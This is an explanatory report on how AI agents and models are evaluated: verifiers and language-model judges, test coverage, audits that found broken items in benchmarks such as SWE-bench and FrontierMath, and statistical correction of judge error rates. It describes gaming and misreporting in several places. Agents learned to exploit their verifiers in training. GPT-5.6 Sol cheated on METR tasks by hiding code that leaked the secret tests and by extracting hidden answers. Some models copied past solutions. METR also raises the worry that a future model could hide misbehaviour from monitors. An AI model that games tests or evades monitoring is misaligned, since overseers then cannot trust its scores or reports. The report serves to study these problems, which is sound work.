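The tests with an idle agent and a perfect solution are necessary but fairly weak, because a verifier can pass both and still ignore a particular rule. *Anchor* acknowledges that using a single specification also has a weakness. If the expert forgets that large purchases need a manager's approval, the rule will be missing from the instruction, the solution and the verifier, so no inconsistency between them will reveal the mistake. When different people write the parts, they sometimes contradict one another, which gives a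 reviewer a chance to notice a problem. An independent reviewer therefore still has to compare the specification with how the business works.

### Narrow checks or broad judges?

Deterministic checks are repeatable and more reliable than judges, but they cover less. Two experiments seem to favour deterministic checks, although neither shows that a team can do without judges.

*ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) describes simulated smartphones on which agents send messages, edit calendars and book rides. Its structured verifier compares the agent's write actions, meaning those that change something, with a reference list:

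1. It checks that the agent used the same tools the same number of times.
2. It matches each reference action to one of the agent's actions. Some details must be identical, such as which email the agent replied to. For flexible details, such as the wording of the reply, a language model decides whether the two are equivalent.
3. It checks that the agent did things in a permissible order and, where the task sets a time, close enough to that time.

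The researchers compared this verifier with a plain judge, which received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B. People had labelled 450 runs as successes or failures.

| | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Structured verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that were good, so nearly half of the runs the plain judge accepted were bad. Recall is the share of good runs that a verifier accepted. These figures imply that about 31% of the runs were good, that the plain judge rejected about 67% of the bad ones, and that the structured verifier rejected over 99%. The plain judge's precision was low partly because most of the runs were bad. With the refund agent, which succeeds 70% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision of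 about 0.85.

The structured verifier had favourable conditions because its designers wrote each task to have a single correct set of write actions and tuned the prompts for this model. An agent fails if it sends a message through the wrong one of two messaging apps, even if the message arrives. This strictness could cause many false rejections on tasks with more than one correct solution. The verifier also ignores actions that only read information, so an agent could read private messages it had no reason to open and still pass. When the team trained an agent against an earlier version of the verifier, the agent learned to exploit it, so the team added another model-based check on the agent's messages.

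The better verifier still uses a language model, but only for narrow questions within a fixed structure. The experiment therefore supports dividing a judge's work into narrow questions and leaving exact comparisons to code.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) reports the second experiment, which involved agents that configure routers in computer networks. The system collects observations from the routers into a dossier and decides whether the change has worked. The researchers altered six sound dossiers to make 24 versions, each with one visible defect. Some included an outdated snapshot, for example, and others included an observation that a later one contradicted.

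Two model verifiers, based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 altered dossiers. They read each one three times and gave the same wrong answer every time, so their consistency was no evidence of accuracy. A rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones. The researchers had written its rules for exactly the four kinds of defect in the altered dossiers, so it would probably have missed a fifth kind. The experiment shows that a team should use code to check for defects it can define exactly. It doesn't show how well either method handles unfamiliar defects, and both models were small.

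Another of their tests shows that the available evidence limits what any verifier can confirm. Of 45 configuration runs, 32 left the network in the intended state. A verifier given only the record of commands rejected all 45, since an accepted command doesn't prove that the routers behaved as intended. The full system, which collected new observations after the change, classified all 45 correctly. An operator may gain more by giving the verifier better evidence than by replacing its model.

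Deterministic checks can also be very unreliable, especially when a model writes them. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that failed every solution to their task. On tasks judged by interactions or a system's final state, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers rejected all the deliberate attacks but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. The models had often tested their verifiers only on solutions that shared the verifiers' mistaken assumptions, or had never confirmed that any correct solution passed. Running one known good solution would expose a verifier that rejects everything, but finding narrower mistakes requires several different good solutions.

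For the refund agent, code should check the $100 limit, the identity check and the final status of the refund, because each has an exact answer and a false acceptance costs money. A judge is better for checking whether the agent explained the outcome clearly. If the judge's error rates are unknown, the part it checks should count as uncovered, but the judge is still worth running. A judge that rejects 67% of bad runs catches faults that would otherwise go unnoticed.

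Requiring a run to pass both kinds of verifier increases false rejections. If the code accepts 95% of good runs and the judge accepts 83%, and their errors are independent, only 79% of good runs pass both. Somebody has to review the other good runs, or the agent has to repeat them.

### Coverage-driven verification

Good checks are of little use if testing never puts the agent in the situations where it fails. Developers of autonomous vehicles address this with coverage-driven verification, a method also used in chip design. They list the dimensions that could affect the car, such as the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other drivers, and divide each into a few values. Each combination of values, such as heavy rain on a motorway, is called a cell. A simulator generates random scenarios, and software records how often each cell has come up and how often the car failed in it.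 Engineers then direct new tests at cells with few trials or many failures, and add dimensions when a failure reveals one they had overlooked.

Testing every combination is rarely possible. Six dimensions with five values each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Engineers therefore often track only pairs of dimensions and let the others vary at random. Six dimensions form 15 pairs with 25 cells each, for a manageable total of 375 cells. This approach may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions are present at once.

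For an agent that handles refunds, the dimensions might include the amount, whether the customer can prove their identity, how old the order is, and whether the customer changes the request halfway through. Existing agent benchmarks cover little of the space that such dimensions define. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* found that the tasks in OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, exercise less than 20% of the features in the paper's taxonomy of the core applications. In the paper's experiment, four rounds of deliberate expansion raised the number of distinct operations tested from 127 to 464, but the tasks still covered only 27.5% of the feature categories.

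A test suite can also try a situation without checking what happens in it. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write tests for chip designs, measures coverage and fault detection separately. An agent's tests must reach at least 90% on each of four coverage measures and detect all ten planted faults. Even among test suites with high coverage, fault detection separated good ones from bad ones.

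Critics object that no list of situations is complete. The objection is especially strong for agents that take instructions in ordinary language, because customers can write anything and the important dimensions may become clear only after something has gone wrong. Supporters accept this and claim only that a list people keep revising directs effort better than no list and makes the known gaps visible.

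That seems right for planning tests, but it gives less support to claims of safety. Testing 95% of the cells means testing 95% of what people thought to write down. The share of newly found failures that require a new dimension would be a useful sign of how incomplete the list is. If half of them still do, the list is far from finished. Cells can also look safer than they are, since 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%.

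Failure rates are a poor guide when someone is deliberately looking for the worst case. A fraudster who finds one phrase that gets a refund without an identity check will use it repeatedly, however rare it was in the tests. The same problem arises when an agent learns to exploit its verifier during training.

### When 90% of runs are judged and 40% of actions are checked

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 conversations and the operator's verifiers judge a random 900 of them, so the dashboard shows 90% coverage. Across all 1,000 conversations, the agent takes 1,800 consequential actions of three kinds: refunds, changes to customers' accounts, and promises, such as a credit next month. A state check reads the amount and status of each refund, and the operator has tested it against human labels. Nothing checks the account changes. A judge reads the promises, but nobody has measured its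 accuracy on them.

| Action | Total | In judged runs | Reliably checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Changes to accounts | 600 | 540 | 0 |
| Promises to customers | 400 | 360 | 0 |
| All | 1,800 | 1,620 (90%) | 720 (40%) |

The 80 refunds in unjudged runs are a minor concern because the other 720 are a random sample. The operator has no such basis for estimating errors in the account changes or promises, and good results on refunds are weak evidence of how accurate those are.

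The 40% figure also gives every action equal weight. A wrong account change could let a thief take over a customer's account, while a wrong refund costs at most $100 if the agent keeps to its limit. Weighting the actions by possible harm might well give a figure below 40%.

Adding a tested check on account changes would raise the share of actions reliably checked from 40% to 70%, with the same 900 runs judged. Judging the remaining 100 runs instead would raise the dashboard's run coverage to 100%, but the share of actions reliably checked would rise only to 44%.

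## What happened when well-known AI evaluations were found to be scored wrongly?

Faulty verifiers have also affected well-known public evaluations, which AI companies use to present new models and to judge how dangerous those models might be. In 2026, several evaluators disclosed that their scores had been wrong, or that a score depended heavily on one debatable scoring rule.

### SWE-bench Verified

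SWE-bench gives a model a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project, along with the code as it was before the project addressed the request. The model has to write the change, which must pass a set of the project's own tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and published 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

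By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

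Most of the faulty tests rejected correct code, for one of two reasons. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail of the original fix that the task didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task didn't ask for. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three faults, so a model that fixes only the one described will fail. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

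The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16.4%. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% where progress had slowed.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, so it had probably learned this in training. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce parts of some original tasks or fixes. Memorised solutions therefore raised the published scores, while overly strict tests lowered them.

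The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong code, because such tests are more likely to belong to the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, which the engineers did not review.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models, built SWE-bench Pro on the same principle. Its tasks are longer, and the 731 in the public set cover four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, to get what its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls a clearer signal.

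In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, then a researcher made the final decision and classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the set) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so the true figure could be higher.

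This 30% is a share of the whole benchmark, so it should be compared with the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified, not the 59.4%. The comparison is still rough because OpenAI audited only part of SWE-bench Verified.

The best model nevertheless scored 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it must have passed at least 56. A model can pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement, reproducing the original solution from memory, or benefiting from tests that are too lax.

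OpenAI found some tests that were too lax. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. An incomplete fix could pass these tasks, but the audit doesn't report how many did. The engineers' figure is about 69 tasks, fewer than the 105 broken ones that the best model must have passed, so lax tests probably don't explain all of those passes.

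Evidence from outside OpenAI mostly concerns models that passed tests without solving the problems themselves, which is slightly different from passing with code that doesn't work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The copied code may well have worked, but a pass earned by copying is weak evidence that a model could have written the code itself. The Qwen team's coding agents, described earlier, took similar shortcuts.

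People outside OpenAI had also noticed the overly strict tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. On the same page, one person described auditing the entire set and finding 15% to 24% of it unsolvable. That person reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after its own audit, leaving companies with two sets of published scores that they could no longer assume were accurate.

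### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. The hardest, in Tier 4, are research-level. A model submits a short program that produces its answer, and a grader checks whether the answer is correct. This check is about as objective as a verifier can be, but it works only if the problem is stated correctly and the reference answer is right.

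The first faults to affect Tier 4 scores were small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. The first fixed a grader error. Epoch regraded the answers it had saved, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained a point. The second fixed a misstated problem. The old answers were useless, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two solved it.

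A much larger correction followed. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, the figure rose to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes of 12 June:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
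| Problems after | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the models' rankings stayed similar. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model could solve every valid Tier 4 problem but the grader rejected its answers to all 19 faulty ones. It would have scored 62% on the old set and 100% on the new one without any change in ability.

Epoch kept the old scores on a separate page marked "old" and started a new series. At first, it re-ran only "a selection of notable models", according to an Epoch post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A model outside that selection had only its old score, which is weak evidence of how it would compare on the corrected problems.

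Scores within the old series were not all comparable either. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold but re-ran only some recent, strong models. Grok 4's 2% score on Tier 4 came from a run in which 8 of 48 attempts hit connection errors, and Epoch generally marked such attempts wrong.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The verifier checks whether the model finishes each level and counts its actions. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) originally defined the score for a level as:

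level score = min(1, h / a)²

Here, a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by the second-best of about ten people. A model that needs 40 actions where that person needed 10 gets (10/40)², or 6.25%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

This code did what its designers had specified, but they came to think the specification was unfair. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two problems that stood out after people had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games. An unlucky early choice could make it impossible for a player to match the second-best person, however well the player did afterwards. And because no level could earn more than 100%, a player who did much better than the baseline on most levels still lost marks for one poor level.

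ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the new rules to 14 April, 20 days after the launch. The baseline became the median person's number of actions, and the maximum score for a level rose to 115%. If the median person needed 14 actions in the example above, and the score is still squared, the same 40 actions would earn 12.25%, almost twice the score under the old rules.

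At launch, ARC Prize Foundation reported these scores under the original rules:

| Model | Score at launch |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% |

The launch announcement by ARC Prize Foundation (2026) gives the score of frontier AI as 0.26%, which matches GPT-5.4's score, although Gemini's was higher.

ARC Prize Foundation estimates that the new rules raise scores by 0.5 percentage points for both people and models, and calls the increase marginal. It is marginal for a person who scores close to 100%, but it is more than any of these models scored at launch. The estimate is presumably an average, so it doesn't show how much each model's score would change. ARC Prize Foundation also released new versions of 15 public games on the same day, so the formula may not fully explain a change in scores on those games, but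 the official leaderboard uses private games.

The differences between the models' launch scores mean little in any case. The scores cover 55 games, and finishing the first level of one five-level game as efficiently as the baseline adds 0.12 percentage points, which equals the gap between Gemini and Claude.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. The horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can run. METR estimates the horizon from the model's success rates on over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

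METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

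The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes the work by permitted means. This can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. It can also overestimate that ability, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

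Discarding the attempts with cheating avoids having to count them as successes or failures, but it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. It also produces an estimate of 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes is nearly seven working weeks. That estimate is mostly extrapolation because it is far longer than any task in the set.

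METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones at software and research tasks. The argument is reasonable but weaker than a direct measurement, because OpenAI was supplying scores for its own model and a trend can't be used to detect a model that departs from it.

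METR also found the discovery of the cheating somewhat reassuring. It argues that if OpenAI's monitoring catches open misbehaviour, it would probably catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. The argument depends on how much hidden misbehaviour the monitoring misses, and METR says that a test before release can't establish this without deep access to a company's internal systems.

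OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post because METR had used confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Evaluation | Who published the fault | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which created it | 18 months |
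| SWE-bench Pro | Outside users, then OpenAI | At least 8 months before OpenAI's audit |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI, which created it | 11 months before the full correction |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation, which created it | 20 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | METR, which ran the test | Published with the result |

In most cases, the organisation that publicly reported the fault had made or run the evaluation. Outsiders had little chance of finding the faults in FrontierMath because nearly all of its problems are private. Keeping problems private protects a benchmark from memorisation, but it also means fewer people can check the answers.

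A fault that rejects correct answers is also hard to notice while models are weak. Suppose 42% of a benchmark's problems reject every answer and the faults are spread evenly. The reported score is then:

reported score = 0.58 × true success rate

A model that can solve 5% of the problems scores 2.9%, and few people would question a two-point loss on a very hard test. A model that can solve 90% scores 52%, a loss of 38 points. The verifier is equally faulty in both cases, but the stronger model loses far more points, so a chart of scores over time would understate progress. Epoch's real faults were probably less uniform than this.

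Better models also make faults easier to find. Epoch used AI to look for errors in FrontierMath, and OpenAI says its agents made it practical to run checks that would previously have cost too much. People still had to confirm the results. On SWE-bench Pro, the human reviewers found 49 more broken tasks than the agents did.

### Can old and new scores form one series?

A team that saved a model's answers can correct an old score by regrading them if only the grader was faulty, as in one of the January FrontierMath cases. If the problem itself was wrong, the model has to attempt the corrected version.

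When a scoring formula changes, old runs should be easy to rescore from a record of the actions, but this may not always work for ARC-AGI-3. To save money, ARC Prize Foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person on a level. If the new baseline also raises that limit, some models that ran out of actions under the old rules might have finished the level under the new ones, and no one can tell which from the old records.

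Removing the broken tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recalculating might make a model's score less accurate. If a model passed 404 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones, removing those 82 would leave it with 373 passes out of 418 and raise its score from 80.8% to 89.2%. But the audit looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so the remaining 418 could still include tests that are too lax. Some of the 373 passes could also come from memorised solutions.

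When a benchmark changes, its owners can run several models on both versions, just as a team would have an old and a new judge score the same outputs. The similar rankings on FrontierMath suggest that this would estimate the average change in score fairly well. But it can't reliably predict the new score of a model that nobody re-ran, because each model's gain depends on which of the faulty problems it could solve. Publishing two separate series, as Epoch did, is therefore better than joining them with a conversion formula.

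METR's 11.3-hour estimate can go on the same chart as its earlier estimates because it follows METR's usual rule. Readers would still need to know how often each model cheated. If an older model rarely cheated, its horizon would be similar under all three rules, whereas for GPT-5.6 Sol the choice of rule changes the result more than twentyfold.

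## How much human checking does a verifier need?

Epoch AI and OpenAI learned how wrong their benchmark scores were only when people checked individual problems. An operator can test an agent's verifier in much the same way, by having people label a sample of runs as good or bad. The labels show how often the verifier is wrong, and the operator can use them to correct its score. But labels are expensive, so the operator needs to know how many are enough and how soon they go out of date.

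### Correcting a pass rate

A verifier's sensitivity is the share of good runs it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad runs it rejects. An operator who knows both can rearrange the equation from the opening example to recover the true success rate:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates the two rates from a set of human-labelled outputs.

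The refund agent's original judge had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and reported a score of 69.5%. The weakened judge had a specificity of 70% and reported 75.5%. The formula gives the same answer for both:

original judge: (0.695 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.595 / 0.85 = 70%

weakened judge: (0.755 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.455 / 0.65 = 70%

But an operator who last measured specificity a quarter ago, before the judge weakened, would use 90% instead of 70%:

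old specificity: (0.755 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.655 / 0.85 = 77%

This is seven points too high, and less accurate than the uncorrected score. The error is larger for the agent that learned to exploit its judge during training. Its score was 89% and its true success rate was 80%, but the formula with the old specificity gives 93%, which is 13 points too high. A correction with outdated rates can therefore be less accurate than no correction, even though it looks more trustworthy.

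### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Even with current labels, the two rates are only estimates. Suppose people label 100 of the refund agent's runs, 70 as good and 30 as bad, and the original judge scores another 1,000. The corrected rate is then 70%, plus or minus about seven percentage points. The 100 labels alone would give a margin of about nine points, so 1,000 extra verdicts from a fairly good judge reduce the margin by only about two points.

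The margin grows quickly as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That divisor is 0.85 for the refund agent's original judge and 0.21 for a judge at the thresholds reported by Jain and colleagues (96% and 25%). With the second judge, a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites an earlier result that the variance grows with the inverse square of the divisor.

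Bad runs are usually scarce, so specificity is often the less reliable estimate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, human checkers had found only three recommended items that were missing from it. The correction pushed three of the four rates for that catalogue below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

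*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) carefully corrects for the errors of GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% (61/70) and its specificity was 96.8% (91/94). The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for both rates, so that the final margin of error included the uncertainty in the rates. They applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, some of which compared comments from two human reviewers. The labelled set contained no such pairs, and the researchers call the assumption that the error rates carry over to them plausible but untested.

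The same assumption is risky when a team compares two agents. Say agent A succeeds 70% of the time and the judge rejects 90% of its bad runs, while agent B succeeds 68% of the time but the judge rejects only 70% of its bad runs. If the team corrects both scores with the rates it measured on A, it gets 70% for A and 75.5% for B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns about this kind of reversal. Using the same two rates for both agents can never repair a wrong ranking, because the formula then applies the same linear adjustment to every score and keeps them in the same order. Jiapeng Li's judges accepted failed patches from stronger agents more often, which suggests that the problem is real.

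### Correcting this week's score with this week's labels

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error on a random sample of the runs being scored, so it doesn't rely on old error rates. Li traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues and uses a version in which a strong judge replaces human checkers.

The weakened judge passes 755 of 1,000 refund runs. People label a random 200 of them and find that the judge wrongly accepted 18 and wrongly rejected 7. Its pass rate on the sample is therefore too high by 11 runs in 200, or 5.5 points, and the operator subtracts this from the overall score:

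estimate = 75.5% + (7 − 18) / 200 = 75.5% − 5.5% = 70%

The counts here are expected averages. A real sample would vary, which gives the estimate a margin of error of about five points. Without the judge, people would have to label about 300 runs to get the same margin. With the original judge, which makes fewer mistakes, the same 200 labels would give an estimate as precise as about 450 labels without a judge.

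The sample has to be random, or the operator has to know how likely each run was to be included and weight the labels accordingly. The Rogan–Gladen formula is more flexible because it uses the verifier's error rates on good and bad runs separately. A team can therefore collect 100 of each, even if bad runs are rare, provided that the runs in each group are typical of that group.

### *Causal Judge Evaluation*

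Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, extend the idea to judges that give scores instead of a pass or fail. A trusted source of labels, called the oracle, scores a small share of the outputs. Software then uses isotonic regression to fit a curve that converts each judge score into the oracle score it typically corresponds to. This method lets the curve rise or stay flat but never fall. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a version that also accounts for response length, since judges often favour long responses. The software then corrects the average error that remains on the labelled outputs, as in the refund calculation, and refits the curve on resampled data to estimate how uncertain the result is.

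They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Five model configurations, including one designed to give poor and confusing answers, answered every prompt. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano and the oracle was GPT-5, so the results show how well a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, but human judgments may be harder to imitate.

| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores |
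|---|---|---|
| Pairs of configurations in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Typical error in an average score (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 95% confidence intervals that contained the oracle's average | 0% | About 95% |

The last two rows leave out the deliberately poor configuration. Calibration improved the ranking only a little, because the raw scores already ranked the configurations fairly well. It mainly improved the averages and their margins of error. With thousands of scores, the usual margin of error around a biased average is so narrow that it almost never includes the true value.

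The paper's headline result is 99% ranking accuracy for $4.05 instead of $55, about a fourteenth of the cost. This comes from the largest sample, with oracle labels for 5% of one configuration's outputs. The $4.05 excludes checking whether the curve also works for the other configurations, which Landesberg and Narayan estimate adds 10% to 20% to the cost at first.

That check, which they call a transport audit, takes 50 to 200 oracle labels for each new configuration or period. If the curve's average error differs from zero by more than chance, the software refuses to report an average score for that configuration, though it still ranks it. Three configurations passed. The deliberately poor one failed, because the curve overestimated its answers by 0.31. (The paper gives 0.48 as its corrected average. But then the uncorrected average would have been 0.79, above the other configurations' roughly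 0.75, so 0.48 is probably the uncorrected figure.)

The software is also designed to report only rankings and upper and lower limits when a configuration's scores fall outside the range of the labelled ones. If the highest judge score with an oracle label is 0.90, the curve has no data above that point and treats a response that scores 0.97 like one that scores 0.90. The restriction stays until somebody labels some of the high-scoring responses, and someone whose agent is improving will run into it often. It is a sensible restriction, but the rankings also need caution, because Landesberg and Narayan point out that an error that differs between configurations can reverse their order.

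Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. If the refund judge weakened as in the earlier example, an audit of 100 runs would detect the change only about a third of the time, and an audit of 200 runs would detect it a little more than half the time.

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the Rogan–Gladen formula on 9,999 pairs of answers. Their method had a typical error of 0.004, against 0.061 for the formula, and its margins were nine times narrower. The judge was mediocre, with sensitivity + specificity − 1 at about 0.41, and the formula treats a barely confident verdict the same as a certain one. But the formula did better in one test that matters for long evaluations. The first answer was better in about half of all pairs. When the researchers changed that share to 30% or 70% in the labelled set only, their method's estimate was off by 14 points, while the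 formula's error stayed below one point. An agent's success rate changes from month to month, so a curve fitted to last quarter's labels can mislead even if the judge treats good and bad runs just as before. Labelling a random sample of runs from the current period solves this for either method.

### How many accepted runs should people check?

An operator may care less about the agent's success rate than about how many bad runs get through. Checking a random sample of accepted runs answers this directly. If a share r of accepted runs are bad, the chance of finding none among n checks is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, it works out as:

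upper bound ≈ 3 / n

After 300 checks without a bad run, the operator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of accepted runs are bad. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 checks. The bound applies only to the kind of work that people sampled, so an operator who wants one for each of ten task classes needs ten times as many:

| Bound on bad runs among those accepted | Checks for one task class | Checks for ten task classes |
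|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

An operator who splits 300 checks evenly among ten classes can therefore get a bound no tighter than 10% for each. For 95% confidence about all ten classes at once, the bound rises to about 16%. Most operators will do better to use their checks on the few classes where a bad run does real harm, and accept that they know little about the rest.

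These numbers are minimums because they assume that nobody finds a bad run. With one bad run in the sample, the bound is about 4.7 / n, so a 1% bound requires about 470 checks. Checks can find bad runs even when the verifier is better than it needs to be. If 0.5% of accepted runs are bad, which is half the permitted rate, 300 checks will find no bad runs only 22% of the time. With the refund agent's original judge, 4.3% of accepted runs are bad, so 300 checks would find about 13 bad runs.

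The bound also depends on reviewers noticing what is wrong. If they miss a third of the bad runs, a clean sample of 300 supports a bound of 1.5% instead of 1%. Adding up checks over time saves money, but the bound then describes the average over the whole period. Someone who checks 75 runs a week reaches 300 in four weeks. If the judge changed at the start of the fourth week, only 75 of those checks cover the new version, which is enough for a bound of 4%.

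### Why rare errors are costly to audit

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, April 2026) studies how many labels it takes to check calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Measuring false acceptance is a different task, but it is hard for the same reason. When errors are rare, most labels only confirm that the work was good, so few provide any information about the failures.

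With an error rate of ε and m labelled cases, the sample contains about mε errors. Wang proves that if this number is well below 1, no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate itself. Measuring the error takes many more labels. For a random sample, the smallest calibration error that can be measured reliably is roughly:

floor ≈ (L × ε / m)^(1/3)

Here L limits how abruptly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence rises. With 10,000 labelled cases and L = 1, the formula gives:

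| Model's error rate | Smallest measurable calibration error | As a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.5 points | About a sixth |
| 1% | 1.0 point | The same size |
| 0.1% | 0.46 points | Over four times as large |

Absolute precision improves as the model gets better, but more slowly than the errors shrink. The values are rough because the proof establishes how the floor changes but not its exact size.

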